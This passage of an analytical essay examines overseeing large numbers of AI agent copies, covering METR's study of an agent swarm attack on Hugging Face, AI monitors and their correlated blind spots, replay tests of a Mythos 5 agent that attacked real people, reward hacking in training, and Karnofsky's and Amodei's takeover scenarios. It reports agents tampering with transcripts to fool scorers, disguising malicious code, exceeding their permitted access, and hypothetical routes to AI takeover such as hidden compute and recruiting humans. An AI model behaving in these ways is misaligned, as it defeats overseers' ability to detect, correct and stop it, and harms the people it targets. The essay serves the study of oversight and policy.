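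Some agents that did find the board refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and left. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the group for consent. It dropped the idea after a third agent objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to get in. Ethical objections could affect what the group did, but METR found that they rarely did. METR counted 533 agents as active on the board around the time of the attack, and over 90% of them joined in.

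METR found little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people. The agents altered records to fool the automated scorer and often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but they seldom mentioned hiding from humans. Exceptions included agents that wrote harmless-looking descriptions for malicious changes to Hugging Face's code. METR cautions that its searches could have missed stronger examples. If its impression is right, the agents went unnoticed for ten and a half days without making much effort to hide from the people responsible for them.

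## AI monitors, and what copying gives the overseers

The insurer's ten supervisors cannot read 17,000 claims a day, but the insurer can copy a monitor as easily as it copies a claims agent. If it starts another thousand agents after a storm, in the same few seconds it can start the monitors that read their transcripts.

### The price of reading everything

Monitoring takes computing power. As a share of the computing it covers, the cost is

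overhead = share of tokens read × (monitor's cost per token ÷ worker's cost per token)

In the AI 2027 compute forecast, Dean assumes that an average monitor uses a tenth as much compute as the models it watches to process the same amount of text, and that it reads half of their input and output. Monitoring therefore adds 5% to the compute those models use.

Dean converts this into a share of a company's total computing by adding the computing that serves customers to the computing that runs AI researchers, then dividing by 20. Dean reports 2% to 4% for 2024 to 2027 and calls the method a "very rough heuristic". The method does not reproduce the later figures. In the forecast for late 2027, 13% of the company's computing serves customers and 6% runs AI researchers. A twentieth of that combined 19% is about 1%, but Dean's table has 4%. The result is close to 4% if the monitors also cover the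 company's other internal work, such as experiments and the generation of training data. Either way, monitoring takes a small share of the company's computing.

The insurer could afford more monitoring than Dean's rule assumes. If a monitor at a tenth of the agents' price read every token, monitoring would add 10% to the bill. The thousand agents use less than a tenth of one rack, so their monitors would need less than a hundredth. Even a monitor as expensive as the agents would at most double the bill.

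Dean's 5% is an assumption, and close investigation costs much more. METR used about $400,000 of computing to study some 1,300 transcripts of the July attack, or roughly $300 each. If the transcripts averaged 2 million tokens, that is about $150 per million tokens. Routine monitoring should be far cheaper, because the investigators were trying to understand an incident and put many questions to the same material. Even at that rate, examining a 9,000-token insurance claim would cost about $1.40, much less than a supervisor's pay for half an hour.

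An overseer can therefore pay to have every transcript read. It is harder to know whether to believe the reader.

### How AI analysts went wrong

METR's investigators found that their AI analysts, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, had much worse judgement than human researchers. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The search for altered transcripts found 96 but missed some, including the transcript of the agent that had started the main message board.

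Results also depended on the wording of the question. A classifier with narrow criteria found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates with looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, were around 50%. A company's reported rate of misconduct would therefore depend partly on how it had instructed its monitor.

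METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors.

More worrying for oversight, the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. The analyst that wrote up one of the disguised changes to Hugging Face's code never plainly called the change malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst check the account, it suggested that the first might have made the episode sound too serious, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

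METR saw no evidence that either analyst meant to mislead, but it could not rule out deliberate deception elsewhere. Sol was the model behind about 5% of the attackers, and METR thought reading about agents colluding might make an analyst more inclined to collude. Since METR relied on Sol throughout, the case cannot show whether another company's model would have been less charitable.

Monitors that read an agent's reasoning also depend on that reasoning being candid. In spring 2026, Anthropic discovered that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for what they wrote in their reasoning. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasons. Training an agent can therefore make a monitor less reliable even if the monitor itself hasn't changed.

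### When monitor and worker share a blind spot

Suppose that a forged invoice fools a claims agent 10% of the time, and that the monitor is equally good at spotting forgeries. The monitor only helps with the invoices that have already fooled the agent. If the two make errors at the same rate p, and their errors have a correlation of r, the chance that the monitor misses one of these is

p + r × (1 − p)

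Out of 1,000 forged invoices, 100 get past the agent. The table shows how many also get past the monitor.

| Correlation of errors | Monitor's miss rate on invoices that fooled the agent | Forged invoices paid, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 0.4 | 46% | 46 |
| 0.7 | 73% | 73 |
| 1 | 100% | 100 |

Begin and colleagues measured the two middle values on general-knowledge questions, finding 0.4 between different small models and 0.7 between instances of one model. At those values, a monitor copied from the agent would stop about a quarter of the agent's errors, and a monitor built on a different model would stop about half. A fully independent monitor would stop 90%.

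Running more copies of the monitor does little to close the gap. With a correlation of 0.7 between copies, any number of them is equivalent to at most 1.4 independent monitors. Copying lets an overseer check more transcripts, but it hardly improves the check on each one.

These figures may overstate the problem for monitors. A worker tries to finish a claim while a monitor looks for faults in it, and giving instances different roles lowered their correlation in Begin and colleagues' experiment. Monitors have also done well when the violation was clear. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that most of its human testers approved, and Vaid's AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. METR's analysts had the harder job of interpreting long, obscure transcripts. I would trust a monitor to notice that an agent had paid an account not on the insurer's list, but much less to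 judge whether the agent's explanation was honest.

Some monitors do not use a language model. The UK AI Security Institute discovered the misconduct in its July 2026 tests when its security monitoring flagged a test system connecting through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute shut down the running tests within about an hour of the alert. A rule about network connections is not affected by a language model's mistaken judgement, but it catches only the activity it was written to detect.

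### Transcripts that no monitor reads

Even a perfect monitor can't catch activity in systems it isn't connected to. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers' coverage that it had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another disclosure, a case in which unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

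An average coverage figure can hide how much this matters. If monitors read 95% of transcripts and catch 90% of the bad ones they read, they should catch about 86% of all bad transcripts, assuming the unread 5% is like the rest. But the unread transcripts may well be worse, because monitoring tends to reach new and unusual set-ups last. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four of the incidents in which Claude broke into real systems took place in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had been monitoring its own coding agents for months, but had largely left tests unmonitored, especially those built by outside partners.

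After the incidents, Anthropic added a classifier that runs during tests. If an agent tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents. It has said its internal systems would have immediately flagged the misconduct in the UK institute's tests. That may be true, but those systems weren't monitoring the tests, which ran at the institute.

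### METR's verdict on Anthropic's evidence

A company has to convince others, as well as itself, that its monitors and tests are good enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) tries to do this with a chain of claims about misalignment, meaning behaviour or goals at odds with what the developer intended. If a model is misaligned only in certain contexts, the report rates catastrophic harm as "likely to be mitigated". If the misalignment is pervasive and unknown to Anthropic, the report rates mitigation as only "somewhat likely" and relies on the claim that such a fault is very unlikely to exist. We should expect monitors to help less in the pervasive case, because a monitor running on the same weights could have the same fault.

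In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

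The review was fairly lightweight, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report and did not test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing and METR kept its conclusions. The reviewers' stated reason for agreeing is uncomfortable because a more capable model would weaken it.

### Testing one model many times

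The properties that let a developer run many copies of an AI worker also let it examine that AI in ways that no employer can examine a person. The developer can present the same situation to thousands of fresh instances, none of which has seen it before, whereas a job candidate who sits the same exam twice remembers the first attempt.

Suppose 3,000 instances handle a test claim and none misbehaves. If the true rate of misconduct were one in 1,000, this would happen only 5% of the time, so the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. The insurer needs stronger evidence, because one in 1,000 would still mean 17 bad claims a day. To show with the same confidence that there is less than one bad claim a day, the developer needs about 51,000 runs without misconduct. At 1,000 output tokens each, one rack could produce them in two to eleven minutes. People would take far longer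 to judge the results, so the developer needs a monitor for the tests too.

The UK institute's tests show why repetition matters. It made 122 runs with seven models in four days and found unsanctioned actions in ten of them. At that average rate, seven runs would have had a 45% chance of showing any. Of the 19 actions found, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance, but it does not help if the model can tell that it is being tested. If one instance recognises a test and behaves better, the other 50,999 will probably do the same, and the result will look precise but be wrong. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. The UK institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often said they were being tested, which makes the improvement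 hard to interpret.

Models also make the opposite mistake, taking real systems for simulated ones. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation, and Claude sometimes kept believing this after seeing evidence that the systems were real. A model that behaves well only when it thinks the stakes are real would be dangerous whenever it mistook real work for an exercise.

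Timing also limits these tests, because a developer may use a model internally for weeks before releasing it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that assessing a whole company periodically is much more promising than assessing one model at its public release.

### Replaying a decision

When an AI agent does something alarming, an investigator can restore the context from just before the decision, change one detail, and see what the agent does over many runs. With a human employee, the investigator has one event and the employee's account of it.

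The UK institute did this in October 2026 with the most serious case from its July tests. A Mythos 5 agent had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The agent's reasoning did not settle whether it honestly believed the project was part of the exercise or adopted that belief because it wanted to continue.

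According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a standard summary of what the agent had done so far, then either let it carry on or asked whether carrying on would be harmful. In some versions, they edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

The edit told the model the truth about its target, but this simple remedy did not lower the rate of attack. When asked separately, the model often agreed that attacking would do harm, then attacked anyway when allowed to continue. In its reasoning, it wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, but never that simulated targets were real. An honest but confused model should sometimes make both errors, so the pattern supports the institute's diagnosis of "motivated reasoning".

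Anthropic ran its own replays from a particular point in the transcript. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The replays show that the original event was typical of this model at that point rather than a fluke. They do not show how often an agent would reach that point in ordinary work, which could be very rarely.

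Developers can run the same kind of comparison on training. Anthropic suspected that flawed practice tasks, which reward cheating, had contributed to its incidents. It trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have, then put the retrained model, the original, and several public models through identical simulated incidents. The retrained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies, and none of the others behaved as badly. Because the retrained model and the original differ only in the extra training, this is strong evidence that such training can produce the behaviour. It does not prove that such training caused the real incidents, and Anthropic does not regard it as the only cause.

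### Undoing what a model has learned

Developers save copies of the weights during training, so if something goes wrong they can return the model to an earlier state, which an employer cannot do with its staff. In February 2026, while Anthropic was training Mythos Preview, it noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that did not mention a reviewer. The model had also learned to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a version saved before the habit appeared, changed the practice tasks and resumed training, which delayed training by three days.

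A correction to the weights reaches every instance, but reverting to an earlier version discards more work the longer a fault goes unnoticed. Anthropic says it did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat until late in training.

If training penalises only the misconduct that a monitor catches, the model may learn to evade the monitor while continuing the misconduct. Anthropic adjusted the classifier it uses during training to reduce this risk. Retraining a model also doesn't change the files its agents share, so corrected agents can pick up old habits from those files.

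### Choosing which transcripts to read

Copies tend to act alike, so a supervisor who sees how one agent handles a suspicious letter has a good idea of how the others would handle it. Supervisors can therefore learn more from a small sample of a thousand agents than from an equally small sample of a thousand people. For the same reason, a hundred more transcripts of the same kind add little, so supervisors should look for different kinds.

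For example, suppose that 17 of the day's 17,000 claims concern houseboats. A random 1% sample will include none of them on 84% of days. If the supervisors instead sort the claims by type and read at least one of each, they will always see a houseboat claim. If the agents also treat all houseboat claims alike, the supervisors will learn how the agents handled the other 16.

This works only for differences the supervisors know about. In Vaid's networks, whether an agent cheated depended heavily on its neighbours, but sorting the agents by task would have put them all in one group. Other agents might behave differently because of a note in a shared folder or an odd instruction 200,000 tokens earlier. Anthropic's risk report says that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

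### Stopping every copy

An overseer who loses confidence in a model can withdraw it, which stops every instance at once. In July 2026, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, and barred its researchers from using it. Firing 1,200 people would take longer, and they could still talk to each other afterwards.

Withdrawing a model does not necessarily remove the problem, because agents running on another model can use any access the withdrawn one left behind, as some did on 19 July. A withdrawn model may also have written training data for its successors. METR's investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's internal model would have influenced later products in this way.

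OpenAI's decision also limited the investigation. METR could read the model's transcripts but could not run the model, so it could not replay the attack with one detail changed, as the UK institute did with Mythos 5. A developer could avoid this by keeping a withdrawn model available to a few investigators in a closed environment, if it trusted the environment to contain the model.

Suspending a model does the most harm to those who relied on it. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over national security concerns, and Anthropic had to suspend access to both. By 30 June, the government had lifted the restrictions. Fable 5 could then be released more widely, while Mythos 5 returned only to a limited group of approved American organisations.

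If the insurer's model became unavailable, its ten supervisors would need 100 working days to process one day's claims. The insurer could keep another developer's model ready as a substitute, preferably one that makes different mistakes, but it would have to pay to test that model on its own systems and keep it up to date. Without a substitute, the insurer would have a reason to leave a faulty model running whenever the fault cost less than stopping the model.

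## From numbers to leverage

A large group of AI instances that people cannot fully check does not automatically have power over them, but Karnofsky argued in a 2022 post on Cold Takes that it could gain that power even if no instance was smarter than a person. He said that AI systems could defeat all of humanity, by which he meant that everyone would be dead, enslaved or forcibly contained.

Earlier writers had mostly imagined a superintelligence that invents new weapons or manipulates people at will. Karnofsky took that possibility seriously but thought the danger did not depend on it. He compared human-level AIs to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. We would worry about those people even if they were no cleverer than us.

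### Karnofsky's argument, premise by premise

The argument needs four things to be true:

1. Many instances exist. Karnofsky's calculation gives hundreds of millions, over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. They could then earn money to rent more chips, and find ways to run more copies on each chip.
2. They are competent enough. Each can do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer, and many have the skills of well-paid scientists, engineers or traders.
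3. Enough of them pursue an end that their overseers would reject.
4. Nobody stops them in time.

Karnofsky assumes the third premise in this post rather than defending it. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate against them. His conclusion therefore covers only what such AIs could do, not how likely they are to try.

Amodei does discuss the third premise, and he rejects the claim that training inevitably makes AI systems seek power because he thinks the argument from incentives is too vague to prove it. But he finds it plausible that some models will develop destructive aims in stranger ways. A model might, for example, imitate the rebellious AIs in science fiction or conclude that it is playing a video game whose goal is to defeat everyone else.

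On the fourth premise, Karnofsky expects warning signs but doubts that they would be enough. In many revolutions, people avoid isolated, hopeless attacks on the government but quickly start fighting once they see that others will join them. AIs might similarly behave well while their numbers grow, apart from scattered incidents that do not persuade the world to stop using AI. The incidents of 2026 were scattered and did not persuade the world to stop using AI, but they do not show agents waiting for a better opportunity.

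A group of AI instances can have leverage without being able to defeat humanity. It can produce so many transcripts that harm goes unnoticed, do so much of the work that switching it off would be too disruptive, or be able to do enough damage that people hesitate to act against it. The argument for each kind of leverage needs different versions of the premises.

### Volume

If the insurer's agents pay five false claims of 4,000 dollars each among the 17,000 they settle every day, the average payout rises by just over a dollar, and a comparison with last month would show nothing unusual. The ten supervisors read a random 1% of claims. They might recognise 39% of the false claims they read, which is the rate at which programmers fixed silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Each false claim would then have about a 0.4% chance of being discovered. The supervisors would need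 about five weeks to have an even chance of finding one, and by then the insurer would have lost about 700,000 dollars.

A monitor that reads every claim would help a lot. Even if it had only a 27% chance of catching each false claim, independently of the others, it would flag at least one on about four days out of five. But if the agents used the same trick every time, the monitor might either flag every false claim or, with a 73% chance, miss them all. The supervisors would also have to pick out the real alerts. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of good claims, it would produce 170 false alerts a day, as many claims as the supervisors can check.

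This kind of leverage needs many instances but no plan. Five agents might each pay a false claim for unrelated reasons, and each needs only the skill to handle an ordinary claim.

Karnofsky describes a more organised version, which he calls "fakery". The AIs find security holes in their company's servers and make it look as if they are all working for the company while they use the machines for something else. If OpenAI ran the 7 million digital workers that Epoch AI estimated, a hidden project involving only 1% of them would have 70,000 workers.

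Such a group would have to hide its computing and network traffic as well as its transcripts. The July agents made small, obvious changes to their own transcripts, which fell far short of lasting falsification.

### Dependence

By now the insurer may have let its human claims handlers go. If it switched the agents off, it would need 1,000 trained people to replace them, each handling 17 claims a day. If hiring and training them took 40 working days, about 680,000 claims would pile up. At 50 dollars per delayed claim in penalties and lost customers, the delay would cost 34 million dollars.

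Suppose the agents have a fault that costs the insurer 200,000 dollars a day, and the developer needs 60 working days to fix it. Leaving the agents running until then would cost 12 million dollars, which is less than switching them off would cost, so the insurer leaves them running. Switching them off would be cheaper only if the fault cost more than about 570,000 dollars a day. If the fault harmed customers instead, for example by underpaying them, the insurer would have even less reason to switch the agents off, unless a regulator or a court made it pay.

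Dependence does not require secret coordination. In this example, the insurer knows about the fault, and the agents may have no aim beyond settling claims. The third premise then requires only a shared fault that the overseers would rather not have, and the fourth holds because stopping the agents is too expensive.

It is hard to say how far dependence on AI has already gone. Amodei writes that some of the strongest engineers he has ever met are handing over almost all their coding to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, about plans to let AI systems take charge, quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" and thinks organisations end up giving more of themselves over to AI whatever their original goal. These are impressions from people inside the industry, and neither measures how much people would lose if they stopped relying on AI.

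Overseers can still withdraw individual models, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in the summer of 2026. But customers who lost access to Anthropic's models could switch to another company's, which they couldn't do if a fault affected every leading model. Stopping a model also stops any monitors that run on it.

### Force and bargaining power

In September 2026, Amodei warned that a swarm as badly misaligned as OpenAI's July agents could soon do catastrophic damage. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he worried such a swarm could, in 6 to 12 months, take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he thought the economic damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

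Such a swarm would still need chips in data centres to run its own copies. The weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 GB, far more than an ordinary computer's memory, so hijacked home computers could help with an attack but could hardly run the agents behind it. On the earlier figures, 100 racks could run between 29,000 and 290,000 agents with long contexts.

Karnofsky calls a place where AIs can run safely an "AI headquarters". The AIs might recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later, and have them rent servers. The site would officially be human property, so the authorities might struggle to detect the danger. The AIs could also spread themselves over several sites.

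A headquarters with enough destructive power could deter a raid even if it would lose the fight. If its AIs could do $300 billion of damage, and a government believed a raid had a 10% chance of triggering it, the raid would have an expected cost of $30 billion. The government might decide to wait, especially if it was unsure what the AIs intended. Karnofsky points out that people already hesitate to attack many relatively small countries for similar reasons.

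Force makes the heaviest demands on the premises, as the table shows.

| Kind of leverage | Competence needed | End that overseers would reject | Why nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Ordinary work | Can differ from one instance to another | Nobody notices |
| Dependence | Ordinary work | A shared fault is enough | Stopping costs too much |
| Force | Expert hacking, or something as dangerous | Shared, and pursued together | Overseers find out too late or fear the damage |

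Shared weights alone do not supply the common aim that force requires.

### Objections and replies

Overseers own the chips, decide how many instances run, and can cut the power if the instances misbehave. Karnofsky grants that this control would hinder hostile AIs, but he expects them to find servers that their overseers do not control. He also expects companies to increase the number of instances because it is profitable. He thinks keeping numbers low would not remove the danger, since an AI that escaped into a world with few others could copy itself with little competition for server space.

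I think ownership is a good protection against force for now, because only data centres can run many copies of a large model, and people can find them and switch them off. It protects less against volume, since an owner has to notice a problem before acting on it. It does almost nothing against dependence, since the insurer can switch its agents off at any time but chooses not to.

Another objection is that having more copies does not give AI systems more access. A million claims agents still cannot approve a payment that needs a director's signature, or enter a laboratory. Amodei answers that AI systems could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and that people often act on behalf of someone they have never met. The human allies Karnofsky describes would also provide access.

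Recruiting people is risky, though. If each recruit has a 1% chance of reporting the scheme, the chance that at least one of 100 recruits reports it is 63%. Some people will also refuse, as the software maintainer did in the UK institute's test. More copies can approach more people, but each approach also risks exposing the scheme. Access therefore seems a real obstacle to force. It is a weaker obstacle to volume or dependence, because the insurer has already given its agents the access they need to do their jobs.

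Other AI systems could also defend people. Mowshowitz describes a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants well-behaved AIs to stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak does not think the current path will achieve this. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or governments does not help if AIs on every side are willing to coordinate against people. The important comparison is then between the total number and resources of AIs and those of humans.

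Amodei's reply applies even if no AIs change sides. AI companies train their systems in broadly similar ways, and all of the systems may derive from a very small number of base models, so the defenders may have the same faults as the attackers. Attack may also be easier than defence with some technologies, in which case a small share of misaligned instances could do great harm even if most instances are good.

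The evidence so far is mixed. The sabotage in Anthropic's experiment with conflicting tasks showed that copies do not automatically take the same side. AI also helped Hugging Face detect and analyse the July attack, though commercial models refused to help with the analysis. Defenders need models that do not share the attackers' faults, and they need permission to use them.

Another criticism concerns the estimate of hundreds of millions of copies. Even if the chips existed, a company might not find useful work for so many new workers within a year. A new medicine or machine needs physical prototypes, trials, regulatory approval and sales staff, and rivals would lobby against it at every stage. Governments might also claim the chips for military work. That could reduce the number of copies doing ordinary jobs, but a hardened military site with its own power supply would be an excellent base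 for AIs to operate from.

According to the same criticism, Karnofsky's conclusion would hold with fewer copies. This is probably right, since about 700 agents were enough for the July attack. But it weakens the argument from numbers, because if a few thousand copies could overpower people, most of the danger would come from their skill and access. Doubling their number would then matter much less than making them better hackers.

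### How much of the "country of geniuses" is number

Like Karnofsky, Amodei imagines a country's population appearing inside computers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that these 50 million geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to.

Fifty million is about 1% of the working-age population that Karnofsky used for comparison, and a sixth of his own estimate of 300 million copies. Amodei's scenario depends mainly on superhuman ability and speed. Each of his geniuses is much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and the country can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. A country of 50 million ordinary people would not frighten anyone by its size alone, because dozens of countries have populations at least that large.

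In his account, copying does explain how so many geniuses could appear at once and why their faults might be correlated.

Amodei also considers what happens if the country follows instructions. A dictator or a company could then use it to seize power. The third premise would be false from the point of view of whoever commands the instances, because the instances would be doing what their commander wants. Everyone else would face the same numbers, and the commander's monitoring would not protect them.

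### Limits on number and budget

Overseers who worry about the number of agents can limit it. On independent tasks, output falls in direct proportion, so a tenth of the insurer's agents would settle a tenth of the claims. A swarm working on a shared problem loses less, because at Ord's values of λ a tenth of the agents would still work at between a fifth and a third of the original speed. They would also produce only a tenth as much text per day for people to check.

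A company could get around a limit on the number of instances by running each one faster. On Dean's hypothetical cluster, this would cut the number of instances 440-fold but total output only about fifteenfold. A limit on computing power avoids this problem.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose such a limit for research that makes AI more capable. AI companies would log every job on their chips, classify each as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals after an independent auditor had checked them. Capabilities research would include training runs, experiments and the AI agents that help with them. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping it at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments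 to use the time to set up stronger rules.

The cap would change what instances do more than how many there are. In one of Larsen and Dean's illustrations, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51% and running classifiers that check for misuse rises from 4% to 11%. All else equal, the increase for serving customers would mean 2.7 times as many instances working for businesses such as the insurer. The cap would therefore slow the growth of AI skill, which matters most for force, but could increase volume and dependence.

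### Waiting before using a new model

Companies can also wait before using new models for AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei recommended a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's own, shorter commitment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

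The wait does not limit how many instances run. Anthropic can continue its capabilities research with copies of the previous model, and can use the new model for safety work straight away. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, argue that waiting delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) so little because this research can continue with a model that is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect on earlier milestones and on Anthropic's separate decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

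| Limit | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

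These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, or from others using its model. They agree partly because they share assumptions, and Lifland describes his figures as medians of very wide distributions. Still, the ranking seems reasonable, because a cap reduces the computing power for research every day, while a wait only makes researchers use slightly older tools. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean rate the two policies about equal, with a slight preference for caps. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more long-term benefits.

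Häggström finds 14 days absurdly short. If AI needed six more generations to reach the level he fears, an assumption he calls optimistic, the waits would total at most 84 days. Amodei himself had hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two".

The wait may be more useful as time for testing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter version in which a company files a fingerprint of the weights with an auditor, then uses the model only for safety tests for a set number of days. The period would start at 10 days and might grow to 90, partly because swarms can have problems that short tests do not reveal. OpenAI's swarm in July went unnoticed for ten and a half days. If a swarm formed on the first day of a 14-day test and went unnoticed for as long, the testers would have three or four days left to understand it.

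The six-week training delay also had a security benefit, which capability forecasts do not measure. According to The Straits Times, the delay allowed Anthropic to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Better protection for the model weights makes it harder for anyone, including an AI agent, to set up copies on servers Anthropic does not control.

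### What slowing down costs

A company that slows down alone risks falling behind. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* argues that each week of delay lets rivals win over customers, investors and researchers with a better model. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, index funds had to buy the shares that day. *Same Song, New Ticker* also objects that outsiders cannot check whether the delay happened, and that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety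 work. An auditor with access to the company's logs could answer much of this objection. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as also saying that nobody should trust self-regulation as "a complete solution".

Countries face a similar choice. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. A one-year US delay would erase the current lead if China kept its present pace. ChinaTalk expects China would also slow down, because it would have fewer new American models to follow. It concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

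Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the more important US lead is in computing power, since the US has about nine times as much as China. As AI improves, that computing power can run more AI researchers and more AI workers in the economy or the armed forces. On this view, the US could slow its research and keep an advantage, because it could still run far more copies than China. But a government that relies on this advantage has a reason to resist any limit on the copies.

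None of these limits would reduce the insurer's dependence on its agents. To do that, it could keep people handling 5% of its claims, which would take 50 staff at 17 claims a day each. They would cost more than the agents, but if the insurer had to stop using the model, it would have 50 experienced people to handle the most urgent claims and train new staff.
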